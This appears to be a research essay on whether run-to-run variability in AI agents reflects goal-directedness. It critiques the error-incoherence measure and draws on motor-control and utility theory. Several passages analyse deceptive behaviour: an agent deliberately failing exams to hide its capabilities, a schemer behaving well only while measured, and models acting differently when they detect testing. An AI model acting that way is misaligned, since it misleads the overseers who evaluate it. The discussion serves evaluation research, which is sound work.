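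Graham and colleagues conclude that this effect alone could produce the main trend with size. They did not re-measure the effect of reasoning length, so that finding has to be judged by the considerations above.

### Measurements on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They wrote 175 questions with clear meanings and either high stakes or obviously preferable answers, so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain contradictory answers. One question was whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

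On average, a model's 20 answers to a question amounted to the equivalent of 1.06 positions, where 1 means that all the answers were compatible. Depending on the model, between 71% and 94% of the questions produced a single position. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on a narrow bad behaviour were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 described itself the same way all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

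These results show that current models can be very consistent when a question is clear and the answer matters. They don't show whether this holds on long, difficult problems, because the researchers chose easy questions and switched off or limited the models' reasoning. Graham and colleagues also warn that a low score does not prove a model is coherent.

Agents' results on harder tasks still vary a good deal between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted 278 computer-use tasks twice, working from screenshots. It passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 17.3% changed outcome between runs, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

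Two other studies illustrate how much the choice of tasks affects error-incoherence. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16, so at least three-quarters of its failures were on cases it sometimes passed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on an Anthropic Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. The agent passed 12 every time, 12 sometimes and 63 never, so about nine in ten of its failures were on tasks it never passed.

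If each run were recorded as a pass or a fail and scored by squared error, GLM-5.1's error-incoherence would be between 0.19 and 0.61, and the Sonnet agent's would be about 0.04 at most. The Sonnet agent's score is more likely to be low because most of its tasks were too hard for it than because it has a misaligned goal, but an observer who took a low score as a sign of such a goal would suspect it.

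Errors within a chain of reasoning also seem to be mostly unstable. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located 3,197 errors and had the model responsible for each one retry four times from the same point. Only 15.55% counted as reproducible, meaning the model got the step right in at most two of the four retries. In the other cases, it got the step right at least three times.

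### A deceptive agent's score

RobertM complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that hide their own goal while appearing to cooperate. In the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the co-author disagreed, arguing that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it consistently produces a particular outcome that people don't want.

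A small example tests this reply. Suppose an agent wants to fail an exam, perhaps to hide what it can do. It knows that A is correct and picks at random among B, C and D with equal probability. Its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its squared error is 2 on every run. The bias² is 1 + 3 × (⅓)² = 4/3, so the variance is 2/3 and error-incoherence is 1/3. The KL version gives about 0.63. If the examiner records only whether each answer was right or wrong, every run has the same result and error-incoherence is 0 in both versions.

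The agent's goal and behaviour are the same in each case, and only the outcome description (the level of detail at which results are recorded) changes. More options make the problem worse. With 99 wrong options, the agent would score 0.49 on squared error, almost the same as an honest guesser, who always scores 0.5.

The co-author's reply is therefore right when the researcher records the outcome that the agent cares about, but it can be wrong otherwise. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent that wanted to leave the software broken might break a different part on each run. Much of this would count as variance if the researcher recorded the result of each test, but all of it would count as bias if the researcher recorded only whether the software works.

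Recording less detail does not always solve the problem. If the record contains only right and wrong, the score for a single question is the model's accuracy. A score of 0 means the model never gets the question right, which either ignorance or deliberate failure could explain. An even less detailed record, such as "gave an answer", would make almost every model look perfectly consistent.

In a later comment, RobertM raised the separate problem that a deceptive system could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. Such a system would answer exam questions as well as it could, so its only errors would be unintentional. If it were right 90% of the time, its score on the measure would be 0.9 or higher. That score would describe the errors accurately but contain no information about the hidden goal.

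### Bias from inability

Bias is equally ambiguous. RobertM argued that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a lack of propensity, where a system could do what people want but doesn't tend to. For example, the smallest imitation optimizers ended far from the bottom of the bowl because they could not follow the path. Their failures add to bias, which the paper associates with a wrong goal, even though nobody would call them misaligned.

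The co-author found the distinction confusing, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way and a lack of ability can cause one. This is a fair point about the word, but the distinction matters for the conclusion. A student who makes the same algebra mistake in every exam has a large bias but doesn't want to fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on questions from a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant passage caused errors in their reasoning but left their answers as consistent as before. Errors of this kind would count as bias, and the passage caused them.

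David Johnston defended the optimizer experiment in the same discussion. He thought RobertM had not engaged with its main result, that bias falls faster than variance as networks grow. Johnston took this broadly as evidence that models learn the right target first, but he considered it an open question how strong the evidence was. One reason for caution is that the training data contained only one objective, so the experiment could show how quickly the networks became accurate but not which of two goals they would adopt.

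Hägele and colleagues recognise a related limit. They divide bias into a part that comes from departing from the training objective and a part that comes from training on the wrong objective, and they believe their own tasks had no meaningful amount of the second. They worry that this second part would come to dominate where the objective is badly specified, since the other sources of error shrink as models improve. Their experiments therefore leave out the situation in which they most expect consistent failure.

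RobertM also thought the optimizer experiment provided almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. The co-author answered that trends in small systems have often continued in very large ones, and expected measurements of this kind to predict better than thought experiments. That record is a good reason to take the trends seriously as forecasts of variance and bias, but it does not establish that either quantity corresponds to having or lacking a goal.

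### What the revision changed

Some of the criticism led to changes beyond the new term "error-incoherence". The co-author who defended the paper's results apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. Hägele and colleagues revised the post to make clear that the score describes the make-up of errors. They also changed a point originally headed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to say that scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent.

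The two abstracts are similar despite the change of name. Hägele and colleagues wrote in the earlier conference abstract that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, then revised this to say that the models' failures become more incoherent. This is a real correction, because the experiments do not measure whether a model's successful runs resemble one another. But in both versions they write that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, without limiting this to errors, and they end by predicting that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

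## Why an agent with a fixed goal can act differently each time

A goal determines which outcome an agent works towards, but it may leave many of the agent's actions open. Unlike Romeo's change of path, which was caused by a visible wall, the variation between an AI system's runs often has no visible cause. An agent with a fixed goal can still vary because randomness helps it, because several routes are equally good, because it is responding to something the observer did not record, or because noise disturbs its actions without changing where it ends up. Each of these produces a different pattern in the agent's behaviour.

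### Randomness that serves the goal

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks each move at random with probability one third averages 0 against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy, because a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely whatever the opponent plays.

A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is easier to beat. An opponent who notices the habit can always play paper, and the player then averages:

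½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25

That is a loss of a quarter of a point per round. A player who followed a fixed sequence could do much worse, because an opponent who worked out the sequence would win every round.

A player who wants to win therefore has good reason to be unpredictable when the opponent is looking for patterns. But the even mixture doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against someone who always plays paper, it still averages 0, while scissors would win every time.

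An observer can change the scores to distinguish this player from one who moves at random for no reason. Suppose that when rock beats scissors, the winner now gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. The aimless player carries on as before. For the player who wants points, the mixture that no opponent can exploit is now rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Paper becomes more common because it beats rock, which has become more valuable. The player's earlier moves still don't help predict the next one, but the new proportions show that the player is trying to win points.

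An agent may also vary its actions to learn which works best. Suppose it can choose between two methods, one that works half the time and one that works 70% of the time, but doesn't know which is which. If it tries each once and sticks with the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie, it has a 40% chance of settling on the worse method. In 15% of cases the worse method works and the better one fails. In another 50% the results tie, and the coin picks the worse method half the time. An agent that keeps trying both for a while is less likely to make this mistake.

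An agent with a fixed goal may try different methods to learn which works best. This is called exploration. If exploration is the cause of the variation, the variation should shrink as the agent gathers evidence and return if the methods start to perform differently than before. Someone who saw only a few early choices might think the agent had no preference between success and failure.

Neither reason explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Nobody was trying to outguess it, and the attempts were separate, so it could not learn from one to the next. Exploration matters more during reinforcement learning, when developers sample many answers to the same problem and train the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has to give different answers for some to score better than others.

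### Many routes to the same result

Sometimes the agent can vary its actions without gaining or losing anything. Research on human movement has found that skilled people can get the same result again and again with movements that are rarely the same in detail.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. An agent takes two actions, x and y, which must add up to 10. On each run:

x = 5 + d + e

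y = 5 − d + e

Here d and e are independent random numbers that average zero. The number d shifts some of the work from one action to the other, so it has no effect on the total. The number e pushes both actions the same way and does change the total. Let d have a standard deviation of 3 and e one of 0.1. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and gives a typical distance from the average.) Then:

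variance of x = variance of y = 3² + 0.1² = 9.01

x + y = 10 + 2e, so the variance of the total = 4 × 0.1² = 0.04

If the two actions varied just as much but independently, the variance of their total would be about 18, and the total would typically miss 10 by about 4 rather than 0.2. Someone who recorded only x would see it range from about 2 to 8 on most runs and might reasonably conclude that the agent had no goal.

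The observer can detect the compensation by shuffling the records, pairing the x from each run with the y from another. If the agent has been adjusting one action to suit the other, the shuffled totals will be far more scattered than the real ones. If it hasn't, the shuffle will make little difference. *Motor Synergies and Their Changes with Practice* describes the same contrast in two fingers that press together to produce a certain total force. When one finger presses too hard, the other either is unaffected or tends to press more lightly.

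Movement scientists extended this idea to whole limbs in the late 1990s with uncontrolled manifold analysis. The "manifold" is the set of all body positions that give the same result, such as every combination of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles that puts the hand in one place. In the two-action example, it is every pair of numbers that adds up to 10. Researchers record many repetitions and split the variation into a part that stays within the set, which doesn't change the result, and a part that leaves it, which does. If the first part is larger, after adjusting for the number of directions in which each can occur, they take this as evidence that the person is controlling that result.

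*Identifying the control structure of multijoint coordination during pistol shooting* applied the method to people firing a laser pistol at a target. The researchers tracked seven joint angles in the arm. The angles varied from shot to shot, but mostly in combinations that left the gun's aim unchanged. This was true throughout the movement, including before the gun pointed at the target.

Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, explained why a good controller should correct only the deviations that interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation brings no benefit and may do damage, because it takes effort and stronger commands to the muscles produce more noise. A controller that forced the body along one ideal path would waste effort on details that don't matter and generally do worse at the task.

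One of Todorov and Jordan's simulations closely resembles the two-action example. Two points start at the same place and have to stop with their midpoint at zero. Under the best control rule they could find, the midpoint varied little, but each point's stopping place varied a good deal. When they changed the task so that the points had to stop together, at any location, the points always ended close to each other, but where they met differed from trial to trial.

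In *Error Correction and the Structure of Inter-Trial Fluctuations*, John, Dingwell and Cusumano (2016) looked for this kind of selective correction in people. Four men played virtual shuffleboard, pushing a handle to launch a puck along a screen and trying to make it stop on a target. The puck's position and speed at release alone determined where it stopped, so a player could release it further along at a slightly lower speed and get the same result. After practice, each man took about 500 shots at each of two levels of friction.

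John and colleagues estimated how much of a deviation on one shot carried over to the next. About 3% of a deviation that would make the puck miss remained on the following shot, compared with about 76% of a harmless one, which would take nine shots to fall below a tenth of its original size. The researchers had not built the target into the statistical model that produced these estimates, but the direction in which the players corrected least was, on average, within a degree of the harmless direction calculated from the physics of the game.

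Researchers can only infer people's goals in such experiments, since a player may care about comfort or speed as well as the target. A computer program's goal is known because someone specified it. Togo, Kagawa and Uno (2016), in *Uncontrolled Manifold Reference Feedback Control of Multi-Joint Robot Arms*, simulated an arm with three joints whose hand had to follow a target from side to side. At each moment, the program chose from the joint positions that would put the hand in line with the target, picking the one the arm could reach most smoothly and with least effort from its current posture. The researchers added noise and ran 100 trials from each of two starting postures. The programmed goal was the same every time, but the joints moved differently from trial to trial, in a pattern much like that of eight people who did the same task.

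People sometimes correct variation that does not affect their goal, contrary to a strict version of the minimal intervention principle, on which they leave harmless variation entirely alone. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, asked 12 people to hold an object still between the thumb and two fingers for about a minute at a time. Only 1–3% of the variation in their finger forces was of the kind that would move the object. But over periods of several seconds, people also corrected the total strength of their grip, which does not affect whether the object stays still. Over periods shorter than a twentieth of a second, they did not correct even the variation that would move the object.

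The slow corrections to grip strength may have served another purpose. In some trials people gradually relaxed their grip, which Rácz and Valero-Cuevas attributed to avoiding fatigue. Variation that doesn't harm one outcome can still affect another, and a person holding an object for a minute has some interest in both keeping hold of it and not getting tired.

### Different solutions from language-model agents

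Programming problems usually have more than one solution, and language models find several of them. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, the same 339 faults to repair in real software projects. For 77% of the faults, the models and the original developer produced at least two different fixes that passed the tests.

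*Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 problems that at least two models had solved. In 94% of them, all the successful models had changed exactly the same functions (the named blocks that make up a program). The models usually located the fault in the same place, even if they wrote different code to fix it. Both studies compared different models, so they show that alternative solutions exist but not that a single agent switches between them.

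Repeated runs of one agent provide more direct evidence. *AfterVibe* (2026) had agents write code three times from the same specification. The successful versions did the same job but differed in structure. The differences were small, with the versions scoring about 0.90 on a measure of textual similarity that gave 0.98 to near-copies and 0.18 to unrelated code.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, recorded the actions models took as well as their answers. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the models could search for a document, read it, or give a final answer. Ten attempts at the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model.

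On some questions, the models seem to vary the means to a fixed end. Depending on the model, between 8% and 38% of questions had at least four different sequences and still had a correct majority answer. But the models were less accurate on questions where their sequences varied more. They were right 82–87% of the time on questions with one or two distinct sequences, and 41–65% of the time on questions with four or more.

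Difficulty accounts for much of that gap, because a hard question can make an agent both less accurate and less consistent in its approach. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between the two weakened, and for the Claude model it disappeared. Even so, an agent that takes varied routes may have several good ways to find the answer, or it may not know how to find it.

Results help to distinguish an agent that has several equally good routes to its goal from one that is lost, because the lost agent will not reliably reach the goal. A tester could also make one route slightly worse, for example by adding a delay to one of two search tools that return the same documents. If the agent was using both tools because they served it equally well, and it had some reason to save time, it should mostly stop using the slow one, whereas an agent that was choosing blindly would carry on as before.

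### Circumstances the observer did not record

A driver crosses a river by the bridge on half of mornings and by the tunnel on the other half. The driver scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, on the agreement measure introduced earlier, the chance that two randomly picked runs match.

Now suppose the driver listens to the traffic report, which on half of mornings says that the bridge is clear. The driver takes the bridge 95% of the time on those mornings and 5% of the time on the others. Within each group, the agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Most of the apparent randomness disappears once the observer records the traffic report, even though the driver's behaviour is the same as before.

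To test whether an unrecorded circumstance explains the variation, an observer can record more about the conditions of each run, group the runs by those conditions, and check whether behaviour is more uniform within each group than across all runs.

An AI agent's conditions can change in many ways that a record of the user's request won't show. A web search may return new pages. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have different memories of two users who ask the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues define a separate test for more trivial changes, such as a database returning the same fields in another order, a new date format, or a renamed setting in one of the agent's tools.

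Reacting to the traffic report helps the driver get to work, so a fixed goal explains it. The order of the fields in a database should make no difference to whether a customer gets a refund. If an agent's decision depends on that order, the variation has a cause, but neither the customer's interests nor any other obvious goal explains it. Once observers find the circumstance that accounts for the differences between runs, they also have to ask why an agent with the supposed goal would respond to it.

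Some models behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested. An observer who mixed test runs with ordinary ones might see a system that sometimes follows a rule and sometimes breaks it, for no apparent reason. The same runs could turn out to be quite regular if the observer sorted them by whether the situation looked like a test.

This is harder to check than the traffic report, because the explanation depends on what the model takes its situation to be, and an observer cannot look that up. A tester can instead keep the task the same and vary the cues, so that the names, files and messages look invented in some runs and real in others. A consistent difference between the two sets of runs would show that the cues affect the model's behaviour, but not why. The model may have a goal that it serves by making a good impression on testers, or it may have learned one habit from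 exercises and another from ordinary work, without any goal that connects the two.

Recording more circumstances also raises the risk of finding a false explanation. If every run has a unique time stamp, sorting by time stamp puts each run in its own group, and behaviour within each group is perfectly uniform. A long enough list of circumstances will always contain one that seems to explain ten or twenty runs. A circumstance counts as an explanation only if it also predicts what the agent will do in new runs.

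### Noise that later steps correct

Sometimes the variation is noise, meaning the agent has no use for it, does not choose it, and is not reacting to anything. What this implies about the agent's goal depends on what happens next.

Imagine walking across a field at night towards a lamp. Each step goes slightly to the left or right of where it should. With your eyes open, you see the lamp drift to one side and turn back towards it. With your eyes shut, every error stays with you and the next one adds to it. In both cases:

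deviation after the next step = k × present deviation + new noise

The number k is the share of a deviation that survives from one step to the next. It is 1 with your eyes shut, and somewhere between 0 and 1 if you make partial corrections. If the noise in each step has a standard deviation of s, the typical deviation is:

- after n steps without correction: s × √n
- after many steps with correction: s / √(1 − k²)

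Suppose two people try to walk along a line, and each step adds a random sideways error of about 1 centimetre. The walker who never corrects is typically 10 centimetres off the line after 100 steps and a metre off after 10,000. The walker who removes half the deviation at every step typically stays about 1.15 centimetres off, however long the walk.

John and colleagues used the same equation for their shuffleboard players, with each shot taking the place of a step. They found that k was close to 0 for deviations that would make the puck miss and 0.76 for harmless ones. At 0.76, the typical harmless deviation is about one and a half times as large as the noise that a single shot adds. If the players had ignored harmless deviations altogether, k would have been 1, and their release points would have wandered further and further. John and colleagues report that no one has yet observed this in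 an experiment.

When an agent corrects random deviations in its behaviour, this is good evidence that it is goal-directed, because it must be correcting towards something. Deviations that accumulate are weaker evidence that it isn't, because the agent may lack the information it needs to correct them. For example, a person walking towards a lamp with their eyes closed may want to reach it but can't tell which way to turn.

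Coding agents can often tell whether their code is correct by running it. *Termination Lag* (2026) looked at every version of the code that agents produced during a run. Among the runs that ever reached a correct version, the first attempt was already correct in 38–82% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. In the rest, the agent started with incorrect code and replaced it. Across all the runs that reached a correct version, agents went through an average of 1.3 to 3.6 distinct versions before they had one.

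In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent also went on to break it and finished with an incorrect one. This is much rarer than repair, but the comparison makes agents look better than they are because it leaves out every run that never reached a correct version, where most uncorrected mistakes would be.

Mehta's question-answering agents had less to check their work against, and often failed to recover from mistakes. Mehta attributes many of their wrong answers to an early wrong action that committed the agent to a mistaken line of inquiry. A majority vote over three attempts raised accuracy by no more than two percentage points, because the agent had often gone wrong in the same way each time. A single uncorrected step can thus lead to failures that look very consistent.

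The repeated coding-agent runs described earlier contain both. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that small early differences between runs grew into different strategies for solving the problem. But a model's overall score changed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. Some of the different strategies must have led to the same result. It is hard to tell how many from the score alone, because the score can stay steady even when the agent solves different problems each time.

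An observer can check whether noise is accumulating by measuring the spread between runs at several stages instead of only at the end. The spread grows if noise accumulates, but levels off or narrows if the agent corrects its errors. Correction should make it narrowest where accuracy matters most. Todorov and Jordan simulated a point that had to pass through two small targets on its way to a third. Its paths spread apart between the targets and drew together at each one. When the researchers made one target smaller, the paths drew together more tightly there.

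The spread between a coding agent's runs could be measured by comparing how many tests its program fails in each. If ten runs have very different numbers of failures halfway through but all reach zero by the end, something has made them converge. If the numbers are almost identical at the start and far apart at the end, nothing has made the runs converge, at least by this measure.

### Comparing actions with outcomes

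The practical rule from these cases is to compare the variation in an agent's actions with the variation in the outcomes. If the actions vary widely and an outcome hardly varies, the agent may well be steering towards that outcome. If the outcome varies as much as it would if the actions were unrelated to each other, there is no sign that the agent is controlling it. Error-incoherence measures variation in whatever the researcher has chosen to score, so it provides only one of the two measurements this comparison needs.

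An agent's actions and its outcome are rarely measured in the same units. The actions might be a list of searches and the outcome a pass or a fail, so the two can't be compared directly. A baseline solves part of this problem. In the two-action example, 0.04 is small because shuffling the actions would give about 18.

Even when all the measurements are numerical, the choice of scale can affect the result. In *Directionality in distribution and temporal structure of variability in skill acquisition*, Abe and Sternad (2013) had 13 people practise a virtual throwing game for six days, making 180 throws a day. They described each throw by the forearm's angle and rotation speed at release. There is no natural way to convert degrees into degrees per second, and Abe and Sternad found that rescaling one relative to the other changed the direction in which the throws appeared to vary most systematically.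 The shuffleboard estimates avoid this problem because the share of a deviation that carries over to the next shot is the same in any units.

For language-model agents, researchers can compare outcomes directly. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) points out that comparing actions may penalize an agent for using a valid alternative. It therefore includes a measure in which a second model checks whether the records of two runs show the same result in the respects that matter to the task. The second model is not given the correct answer, so two runs that fail in the same way count as a match. That is the right choice for studying goals, since an agent with an unwanted goal may reliably produce an outcome that counts as wrong under a marking scheme.

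To apply the rule, an observer still has to guess which respects matter. Suppose the observer of the two-action agent thinks it is trying to keep x and y equal. The difference between them is 2d, which has a variance of 36. Independent actions would give a variance of 18, so by this standard the agent does worse than one that isn't trying. An observer who looks at the sum of x and y will find, from the same behaviour, that it is almost perfectly controlled.

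Real tasks raise the same difficulty. Peng and colleagues measured how much computing work different correct fixes required, and found reliable differences in 42% of the problems that had more than one. In one case, the slowest fix took more than twice as long as the fastest because it brought back a bulky component that the developer had deliberately removed. Whether these fixes count as the same outcome depends on whether the observer cares about speed or only about passing the tests.

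The researchers in the pistol experiment dealt with this by testing several guesses about what people were keeping steady: the gun's aim, its position in space, or the arm's centre of mass. The last two showed signs of control earlier in the movement, but not at the moment of firing. The aim showed the clearest difference between harmless and harmful variation, and it also determined whether the shot hit.

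Comparing guesses works best when the observer lists them in advance and tests the best one on new runs, because a long enough search will find some quantity that stays steady by chance. A steady quantity may also have nothing to do with the agent. If two pipes together always drain a full ten-litre tank, the amount from each may vary from day to day, but the total will be ten litres without any control. To rule out such an explanation, the observer has to change the conditions, for instance by adding an obstacle, and see whether the outcome stays the same.

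## Testing whether choices fit a utility function

An observer who doesn't know what an agent is trying to achieve can offer it choices between outcomes and look for a utility function that fits everything it chooses. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when such a function exists. Their result provides a precise test of whether an agent's preferences are coherent, but passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal.

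### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
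- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

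Continuity also provides a way to measure utility. Suppose an agent likes plums best, pears least and apples in between. We can give a plum a utility of 1 and a pear a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting an apple for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of a plum and a 30% chance of a pear, an apple has a utility of 0.7. Independence then ensures that these numbers predict the agent's choices between more complicated gambles. The theorem applies even if the agent doesn't calculate anything or store the numbers.

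### What a violation costs

The usual argument for the axioms is that breaking them wastes resources. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley, for a total of $150. As with the fruit trader, no utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than itself.

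Breaking independence can also leave an agent worse off. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with each chance of winning divided by ten, so independence requires preferring the same prize in both.

Suppose a player with these preferences holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a penny to switch to the 9% chance of $5 million. The draw has two stages, and the first eliminates the player nine times in ten. If the player survives it, the options are a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to switch back. Arbital bases its prediction that highly optimized agents will appear coherent on losses like these.

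### Sensible choices that break the axioms

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices, for instance at what the chooser is trying to do. One of his examples is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. The contradiction disappears once the observer records "takes the last apple" as a separate outcome, because the guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

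An extra option can also carry information. Sen imagines someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine changes what the guest believes about the host, and so changes the value of staying for tea.

Houston, McNamara and Steer showed in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (2007) that an animal can make circular choices while maximizing its fitness. Its best choice depends on its energy reserves and on the food it can expect to find later, so the value of one option can depend on what the other option is.

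A simplified animal illustrates the mechanism. It needs an average of 10 units of energy a day and otherwise wants to avoid predators. A hedge provides 8 units in complete safety, a meadow provides 11 at high risk, and an orchard provides 20 at moderate risk. Each day the animal feeds in one place, and it takes a risk only when its reserves are low. With two places available at a time, it behaves as follows:

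- Hedge or meadow: it needs the meadow on two days in three, because ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 11 = 10.
- Hedge or orchard: it needs the orchard on only one day in six, because ⅚ × 8 + ⅙ × 20 = 10.
- Meadow or orchard: it always chooses the orchard, which is both richer and safer.

The animal more often chooses the meadow over the hedge, the hedge over the orchard, and the orchard over the meadow. These preferences form a cycle, as in the taxi trip, but here every choice is part of the safest way to get enough food. An observer who also recorded the animal's reserves would see that it follows a single policy.

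An agent can also violate completeness without wasting anything. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to when the medical career pays an extra $100 a year. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. If the person had been indifferent between the two careers, the extra $100 would have made them prefer medicine. A preferential gap seems to make the person exploitable, because they could trade medicine with the bonus for music, then trade music for medicine without the bonus, and end up $100 a year worse off.

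The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), replied that the person can avoid this simply by never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. A person who follows this rule and has turned down medicine with the bonus will refuse medicine without it. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must either satisfy all the axioms or be open to exploitation.

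John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent may still have a reason to fill its gaps. They picture it as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one trade would give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, while another trade would do the reverse. The committee blocks both trades, although each member would gain 2 points if they agreed in advance to accept both. If this is right, an agent may close its preferential gaps as it improves itself. But the agent already had aims before the gaps closed, since the committee members' aims make the agreement worthwhile.

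### Passing the test without a goal

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the outcomes are complete histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it did and 0 to every other history. Similarly, the taxi passenger's choices fit a utility function if the passenger wanted to ride in a circle.

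One way to block this is to allow only outcomes that somebody might plausibly care about. Few people would care about the exact pattern of a robot's twitches. But the test then depends on a judgement about what matters, and a strict limit may exclude reasonable goals. A candidate who wants to win an election without cheating cares about how the result came about as well as who won. If the only outcome recorded is who won, an observer can't distinguish this candidate from one who is willing to cheat.

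Whether a rock's "choices" fit a utility function depends on how the observer describes them. A rock left in Berkeley with a taxi waiting to go to San Francisco stays where it is. It also stays if left in San Francisco with a taxi to San Jose, or in San Jose with a taxi to Berkeley. It never pays for a taxi, however its choices are described. If each stay counts as a preference for that city over the taxi's destination, the rock prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Berkeley, which violates transitivity. If the options are "stay" and "move", the rock always chooses "stay", and its choices fit a utility function.

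The test is informative when the researcher fixes the list of outcomes in advance. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would make circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time, so an agent that almost never does this has some order in its choices. That order may have nothing to do with goals. For example, a program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically would never make circular choices.

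### How a 60/40 split can fit one utility function

A language model that must answer "A" or "B" may choose A 60 times in 100 and B the other 40. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed that this can be what a stable utility looks like with noise added. Behind each token's probability is a score, and sampling works exactly as if the software added a certain kind of random number to each score and picked the highest total. If the scores are utilities, then:

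P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g / T))

Here g is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets the amount of noise. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split in favour of A corresponds to a gap of about 0.41. With the same gap, and so the same preference for A, the model would choose A 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 55% of the time at 2, and every time at 0.

Testing whether a model's choices fit a stable utility function takes at least three options, because some difference in utility can explain any split between two. Suppose the model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. If the noise in its choices is logistic, the two utility differences add up to 0.81, so it should choose A over C about 69% of the time. If it does, one utility function with noise fits all three splits. If it instead chooses C over A 60% of the time, its majority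 choices form a cycle and no single ranking fits them.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that an agent whose choices form this circle might still be following orderly rankings, but switching between several of them. For example, it could rank A > B > C in two runs out of five, and B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A in one run each. A then beats B in three runs out of five, B beats C in three, and C beats A in three. Each run is consistent on its own, as with the system that works to save money in one run and to give it away in the next.

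### Language models' choices between outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times each, and combined the answers. They then fitted an average utility and an amount of noise to each outcome, and checked how well these predicted choices left out of the fitting.

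The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest, whereas random choices would produce 25%. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes, as the axioms require. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

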